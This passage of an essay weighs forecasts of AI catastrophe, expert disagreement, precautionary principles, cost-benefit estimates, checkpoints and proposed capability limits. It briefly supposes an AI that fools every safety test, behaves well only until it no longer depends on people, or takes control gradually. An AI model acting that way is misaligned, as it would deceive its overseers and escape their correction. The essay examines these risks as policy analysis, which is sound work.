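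Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% deserves much less trust than the same figure from an insurer, and treating the difference between 3% and 5% as meaningful would be a mistake. But poor forecasts can still contain some information. Even in the disappointing 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, low but better than chance, between the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did. Long-term estimates can also show what people think the risk depends on, even when the estimated level of risk is unreliable.

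For example, in May and June 2026 the LEAP panel estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put this at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They could all be wrong about the level of risk, but they agree that the pace of progress affects it, despite disagreeing about much else.

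Careful panels also have trouble wording their questions. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, it corrected its report of one early result after a reader noticed that the question had asked panellists to predict what other panellists would conclude, rather than how likely the outcome was. The panel's forecast for general AI still has a similar form. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and expects this in 2050 if it happens at all.

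The same survey shows how quickly forecasts go out of date. The experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI could do 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel also disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave this a probability of about 81% or more, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

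### What disagreement among experts means

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that wide disagreement among experts is a sign of an immature field, not a reason to put off worrying, as people often assume. Engineers in a mature field do not disagree so widely about whether a machine might kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

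Immature fields are usually safe, because people can't build what they don't understand. Physicists were nowhere near making an atomic bomb while they were still arguing about the basic properties of matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is different, because developers train systems without understanding how they work inside. They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow larger and larger bombs in the same way while still arguing about what the bombs would do.

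This is a good reply to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring, but it also makes Yudkowsky and Soares's own confidence harder to justify. If AI research is still at the stage of alchemy, as they put it, their theory of how a superintelligence would behave is as untested as everyone else's. They accept that disagreement does not prove their conclusion and advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

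A person can sometimes predict a result without being able to predict the steps. An amateur who plays chess against a leading program will lose, although nobody can say which moves the program will make. People who expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity often reason this way. But the chess prediction is safe because programs have already won a huge number of such games. There is no comparable record of contests between humanity and a smarter opponent, so the prediction about superintelligence has to rest on argument alone.

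People who closely follow the same evidence still disagree. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His view changed over about three months, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics.

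Patel mainly argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians care most about new concepts, and there is little evidence that AI can come up with important ones. AI companies mainly want methods that work, so a system that tests thousands of combinations of existing ideas could be very valuable to them. The argument is plausible, but it is about how quickly AI will improve. Progress in mathematics provides much less evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

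Two weeks later Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Christiano is also more worried than Erdil. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year.

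Erdil attributes most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to their different estimates of how likely a software-only intelligence explosion is. This disagreement is more useful than the one in the tournament because measurements over the next few years should show who was closer. Both agreed that even the lower probability was high enough for society to need a plan. If no explosion has happened by 2029, that will be evidence for Erdil's view of AI progress, but it will not settle whether a later superintelligence would be safe.

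A large change of mind may be a sensible response to new evidence or an overreaction. Alexander says that users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their date for general AI about 20 years closer after GPT-3 came out in 2020, then moved it back about 15 years for no clear reason, and later brought it forward again. Patel gives reasons for the change, which readers can assess, but the new forecast doesn't deserve extra weight merely because it is new.

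### Where expertise exists

Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often expert at some parts of their job but not others, and may not notice when they move from one to the other. The same applies to arguments about fast AI, which combine questions with very different amounts of evidence.

| Part of the argument | Who has relevant experience | How they learn that they were wrong | What remains beyond their experience |
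| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How fast hardware can run | Chip designers and physicists | They build and test the chips | How many steps human-level thinking needs |
| What present AI can do | AI developers and evaluators such as METR | New models do better or worse than they predicted | Systems too capable for existing tests |
| How AI will affect the economy | Economists who study growth and automation | Economic data arrive over years or decades | An economy in which machines do nearly all the thinking |
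| Whether people can contain an AI | Computer security specialists | Attackers find weaknesses they missed | An attacker cleverer than any person |
| What goals a superhuman AI would have | Researchers who test weaker models for deception and other bad behaviour | Models misbehave in tests or in use | A system that can recognize and fool every test |

Expertise is strongest in the first two rows of the table. A chip designer's opinion on whether a processor could run ten times faster deserves real weight, but the designer has no special knowledge of whether a mind running on that processor would be friendly. Security specialists are an intermediate case. They have long experience with clever opponents who adapt to defences, which is closer to containing an AI than most people's experience is. But those opponents have all been humans, or AI systems much weaker than the ones in the risk arguments.

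Nobody has had practice at putting the parts together, which is also necessary. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, multiplies six probabilities. If a panel of specialists could place each of six probabilities between 50% and 80%, the product could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 26%. The total can therefore be very uncertain even with fairly good knowledge of each part, and for some of the steps nobody has good knowledge.

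The lack of experts on the whole question counts equally against people who warn of disaster and people who are sure that nothing will go wrong, though it is sometimes used only against the first group. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand is claiming to be 99.9% confident about how systems that do not yet exist will behave, and how people will respond to them. Kelly's advice in 2008 that readers could relax was also a forecast, and he had no more experience of superhuman AI than the people he criticized.

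Alexander gives a similar warning about predicting when powerful AI will arrive. Some people hear that nobody knows the date and conclude that it must be far off, while others conclude that it must be close. Both groups overlook that the uncertainty runs in both directions. He also notices that each side tends to see bias only in the other side's forecasts.

Forecasters' estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on which comparison they start with, because they get so little feedback to correct them. Someone who starts from humanity's survival of every new technology so far will arrive at a low probability, while someone who starts from the many species that died out after humans arrived will arrive at a high one. No specialist has the experience to say which comparison is the better guide to AI, but that uncertainty does not make every outcome equally likely.

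## The case for precaution before such systems exist

Governments and AI companies have to decide how to treat very fast AI while its risks are still uncertain. They can wait for better evidence, but waiting has risks too. The argument for acting early has four premises:

1. People may build an AI that can do everything a person can, much faster.
2. Such a system could cause harm that nobody can undo.
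3. The time between a clear warning and the harm may be short.
4. Effective safeguards may take longer than that to develop and agree on.

Suppose the safeguards take T years to prepare, and a clear warning comes W years before the harm. Waiting for the warning works only if:

W ≥ T

If preparation takes six years and the warning comes two years ahead, people have to start four years before they have clear evidence.

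Speed matters mainly to the third premise, because a fast system could carry out a plan in days if the plan consisted mostly of thinking. Fast AI could also shorten the preparation by doing much of the safety research, but it could not make legislatures work at the same pace. The EU's AI Act, for example, took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

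The legal scholar John McGinnis, whose view Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) discuss in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argues against regulating this threat until regulators know more, because regulation would slow progress whose benefits are certain. Waiting is good advice if the warning will come early enough. The four premises imply only that it may not, so they support starting early but don't show what to do or how much to spend.

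### Acting before experts agree

Karnofsky had some sympathy for readers who find the subject too wild and notice how few people discuss it. Such readers may want to hear no more about it until hundreds or thousands of experts agree about it as they do about climate change. His three reasons for not waiting that long apply to any AI powerful enough to transform the world, whether or not it thinks quickly.

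One argument for acting early is that there may not be time later. Karnofsky compares the arrival of such AI to the COVID-19 pandemic in slow motion, since the evidence points to something big but institutions have no routine for handling it. He also argues that if greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not exist, it would be a mistake to wait decades for the science to develop before cutting emissions. These comparisons show that delay can be harmful, but nobody can yet observe a superhuman AI the way people could observe the virus and measure the gases.

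Another reason is that taking an idea seriously is a good way to find out if it is wrong. Karnofsky and his colleagues first asked AI researchers and economists to look for fatal flaws, but could not state their arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute them. They then wrote the detailed reports and commissioned the reviews. Karnofsky reasons that if the best critics still find the subject too silly to discuss, they are more likely to respond once the idea has some influence.

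More attention may not settle the matter, however. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, observes that people in this debate change their minds about small points but rarely about large ones. He thinks many follow their friends because the arguments on both sides are weak. He also gives three reasons why strong evidence is hard to get in advance:

- The most convincing argument would describe a detailed way to cause human extinction, and publishing it would create a danger.
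- A convincing argument would lead people to prevent the disaster, so the prediction would not come true.
- Any plan that people can describe in full does not require superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen takes the risk seriously, but he points out that these obstacles would exist even if the fears were baseless. The lack of a convincing disaster story is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe and no evidence that it is dangerous.

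Karnofsky's remaining reason is that anyone who ignores every claim that lacks expert consensus will never be among the first to act on a new problem. This is true, but the same argument could be made for any false alarm. Karnofsky's answer is to look for flaws in the idea as thoroughly as is practical, and not to dismiss it only because experts have yet to agree.

### Weak and strong precautionary principles

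The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, written by scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity that poses the threat.

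*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) uses a finer division by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The last column of this table adds an example for AI.

| Version | Rule | Possible application to fast AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A government may require safety tests before anyone has proved the danger |
| Margin of safety | Limits must lie below the level where harm appears or where people predict it | Developers must stop well short of the ability that testers consider dangerous |
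| Best available technology | People who create an uncertain but serious risk must use the best safeguards, unless they show that the risk is negligible | Developers must use the best known security and monitoring |
| Prohibitory | People may not create such a risk at all, unless they show that it is negligible | Nobody may train such a system before showing that it will be safe |

Sunstein considers the weak versions of the precautionary principle obviously right, since people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. He still finds them useful for answering people who demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

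He objects that the strong version forbids every option, because every option carries some risk. Suppose a government bans the development of faster and more capable AI. If Amodei is right that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade, the ban would let people die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. A national ban might also leave the work to less careful developers abroad. The strong version therefore prohibits the technology, the ban, and waiting for more evidence, since waiting could allow either kind of harm.

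Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Films have made a robot uprising easy to picture, while a patient who dies because a drug arrived ten years late is hard to picture. But the same habits can also make people complacent about AI, because nobody remembers an AI catastrophe.

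Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that putting the burden of proof on companies gives them a clear message to research the risks of their products. It also avoids paralysis in practice, since the rule applies only to the company that wants to introduce the risk. For AI, it is hard to decide what would count as proof. Nobody knows how to show that a system much smarter than its testers is safe, so a strict rule would effectively ban such systems until somebody found out how.

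Decision theorists have a more exact rule, called maximin, for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, so maximin selects the second. Gardiner recommends the rule only when four conditions hold: the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, the threat is realistic, and people care little about the gains they would give up.

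AI may meet the first three conditions, but it clearly fails the last one. Sunstein makes this point in a later paper, *'We simply do not know'*, where he warns that removing AI's worst cases would also remove extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He adds that a society that spent heavily on every uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for serious dangers that are 90% likely. Earlier writers used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples he finds badly out of date. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He lists AI among the possible cases.

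### A legal duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI's existential risk. They base this duty on the precautionary principle combined with the right to life.

Druzin and colleagues infer that precaution has become a general principle of international law because many treaties include it, first on the environment and later on public health and biotechnology. They then turn to human rights law, which requires states to protect people's lives as well as not to take them. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee wrote that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. In a later case against Australia, the committee considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but it can require a state to control what companies do on its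 territory. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the risk from AI and set up rules for licensing and supervising it, though they leave the content of those rules to others.

Their footnotes also contain substantial evidence against the conclusion. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. The International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof. The European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate" risk in cases about protecting particular people from attack. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in 2019, but it was writing about the environment, so extending precaution to AI is an argument by analogy, which a court could reject.

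It is easier to defend a weaker reading of the law, under which precaution permits states to regulate uncertain dangers but does not require them to. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a country may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists. A government that restricted dangerous AI could use the same defence if another country complained that the restriction broke trade rules.

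### What preparation is worth

Even a government that is free to act has to decide whether a measure is worth its cost. Nielsen objects to the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. The relevant quantity is how much a particular measure would change the risk:

expected loss avoided = probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss

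Suppose the probability of human extinction without preparation is 1%, and a $200 billion programme of research and monitoring would cut that risk by a tenth. Suppose also that extinction would cost $1,000 trillion, a deliberately low figure that is less than ten years of the world's economic output. The programme would then avoid an expected loss of $1 trillion, five times its cost.

All the numbers in this table are invented except the probability in the second row, which is the median superforecaster's estimate.

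| Measure | Probability | Share of risk removed | Cost | Expected loss avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | 1% | 10% | $0.2 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Preparation, lower risk | 0.38% | 10% | $0.2 trillion | $0.38 trillion |
| Preparation that hardly works | 1% | 1% | $0.2 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Preparation that backfires | 1% | −1% | $0.2 trillion | −$0.1 trillion |
| Long worldwide halt | 1% | 50% | $20 trillion | $5 trillion |
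| Long worldwide halt, higher risk | 10% | 50% | $20 trillion | $50 trillion |

The cheap programme's break-even probability is 0.2%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that, so their dispute about the size of the risk would not affect the decision. The decision depends on whether the preparation works. Nobody has measured its effect, which could be zero or negative, for example if a safety programme gave developers false confidence.

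The expensive halt, by contrast, breaks even at a probability of 4%. People who accept the superforecasters' estimate should therefore reject it, while people who accept Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% should support it. The case for a halt thus depends much more on the exact level of risk than the case for early research does.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small probability by a huge loss can also lead to absurd results. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a little money and threatens to use magic powers against an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But however small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can threaten enough people to make paying look worthwhile.

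*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a similar charge against efforts to treat extinction from AI as a global priority. It compares these efforts to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite too, so it outweighs every other problem.

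The charge is justified when the argument depends almost entirely on the size of the loss. If the probability of catastrophe were one in a trillion, the $200 billion programme would break even only if the loss were 2 trillion trillion dollars. Anyone relying on such a small probability would also have to consider equally remote dangers from delay. Good, for example, thought in 1965 that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

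The charge does not fit the earlier example, in which the loss is finite and the break-even probability is one in 500. People commonly insure against less likely events. Critics can still argue that the probability is far below one in 500, but they need to give reasons for their estimate, just as those who warn of disaster do.

Richards and colleagues also point out that the world spends little on preventing asteroid strikes, although one could wipe out humanity. But astronomers do track large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to test whether the impact could change the asteroid's path. The comparison is a good argument for modest precautions and against making the risk of extinction from AI one of the world's highest priorities.

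### The objection that language models are the wrong kind of system

Some critics reject the first premise, at least for the near future. Yann LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. Part of his argument is mathematical. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is:

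(1 − e)ⁿ

Current AI agents run their code, find errors and correct them, and they often complete software tasks that involve writing many thousands of tokens. The argument that small errors compound relies on the weak assumption that models cannot recover from them. Under that assumption, with an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts.

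LeCun argues more broadly that a system trained mainly on text lacks a good model of the physical world and cannot plan well in it. He expects human-level AI to need a different design, and has compared today's safety debate to asking in 1930 how to make jet engines safe. If he is right, much of the current research on controlling language models may not apply to human-level AI. But a different design could also be dangerous, and LeCun is working on building one.

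The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison assumes that people would have a very long warning before AI became dangerous. A Martian colony of 1,000 people that grew by 3% a year would need about 540 years to reach the Earth's present population, and anyone could track its growth by counting people. AI has improved far faster than that, and nobody has an equally simple way to measure how close it is to becoming dangerous.

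The objection is a good reason to prefer preparations that do not depend on one AI design. Better computer security would help against a dangerous language model or its successor, but a method for monitoring a language model's written reasoning might be useless against a system that does not reason in words.

### Waiting for checkpoints

Richards and colleagues propose that people watch for "checkpoints" before giving the risk a higher priority. They argue that one species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that AI cannot yet do any of these on its own. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive.

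| Checkpoint | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Machines run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories and power stations | Not passed, since all of these still need many human workers |
| AI has independent control of weapons of mass destruction | No government is known to have allowed this, though armed forces use AI to help choose targets |
| AI's infrastructure and energy use expand greatly | Passed in part, since companies have built data centres on a very large scale, but people still approve and build them |

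The supply-chain checkpoint is especially useful for addressing worries about speed, because building automated mines and factories takes years of physical work that a fast mind could not finish in an afternoon. The data-centre checkpoint has been less useful. The essay gives no figure for how much expansion should cause concern, so the expansion happened without an agreed point at which to decide whether to change course. A checkpoint can trigger action only if people decide beforehand what counts as passing it and who must then act.

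The proposal also covers only part of existential risk. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason not to kill them, but it could still take control of them. In the gradual scenarios of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues, people lose their influence while many of them keep working. An AI with harmful goals might also behave well only until it no longer depended on people. Richards and colleagues suggest countering manipulation by AI with the kind of training and software that people already use against online fraud. This would help against current systems, but nobody knows how well it would work against a much more capable one.

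### Distorted laws and the case for resilience

Richards and colleagues also worry that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and rules written for a hypothetical superintelligence may be poorly suited to present problems. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly might make a rogue system less likely, but it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

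In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and find many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers cover infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues believe that such speculation already affects policy, and cite critics who say that proposals like California's bill SB 1047 draw attention away from the harms AI causes now. The review gives good reason for caution about the academic literature. But it excludes books, blogs and other work without peer review, where much of the debate takes place, so its findings may not apply to the best-known arguments.

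The evidence that these fears have distorted laws is also mixed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but California's governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its definition of critical harm included damage of $500 million or more, which a cyberattack by a system much weaker than a superintelligence could cause. Druzin and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, do not directly address extinction.

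Narayanan and Kapoor offer an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, since this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Examples include stronger computer defences, accident reporting and whistleblower protection.

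Resilience is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. The lack of large effects on employment so far also fits the slow adoption that its proponents expect. But resilience requires that something survive the initial damage and that there be enough time to repair it, so it suits a market crash or a power cut much better than a permanent loss of control. Anyone who thinks such a loss is possible has a reason to want prevention as well.

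### Research, monitoring, limits and a halt

Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Measures that cost little and are easy to reverse are also sensible first steps.

| Response | Main cost | Reversibility | What it needs in order to work |
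| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research on safeguards | Money and skilled people | Funding can stop, but nobody can withdraw published knowledge | Results that apply to the systems people eventually build |
| Monitoring | Testing, and some loss of company secrecy | High | Tests that detect the danger, and people who act on the results |
| Conditional limits | Little until a system reaches the limit, then delay | Governments can raise a limit, but may be unable to recall a released model | A measure that tracks the danger, and developers who comply |
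| A halt | Delayed benefits and the cost of enforcement | Governments can lift it, but cannot recover the lost time | Compliance by nearly everyone able to build such systems |

Nielsen notes that practical work on making chatbots behave well also speeds up AI development, because it makes chatbots more attractive to customers and investors. He is torn about whether people who fear superintelligence should do such work, because it is the easiest way to test safety ideas on real systems.

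The AI industry is now discussing conditional limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits in November 2026. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. This would replace vague checkpoints with agreed ones, though OpenAI also wants to keep building smarter AI and has a commercial interest in where the limits are set.

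The proposed measure is perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better predictions produce lower perplexity.

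A limit on perplexity could miss much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so companies could keep improving their models this way and stay within the limit.

Perplexity also does not measure speed. The Standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol use the same weights at the same precision, so they should have nearly the same perplexity, although Ultrafast writes up to 14 times faster. A company could stay within the perplexity limit while making its system 1,000 times faster or running a million copies. An agreement meant to cover these dangers would need separate measures, such as how long a system takes to complete a set of tasks to a skilled person's standard, and how many copies its owner can run.

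A halt would avoid the problem of choosing a measure, but it is much harder to achieve. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no pause followed. A halt that covered only some developers would let the others catch up. One that covered AI training but not chip production would let hardware keep improving, so the first system built afterwards might think faster than one built today.
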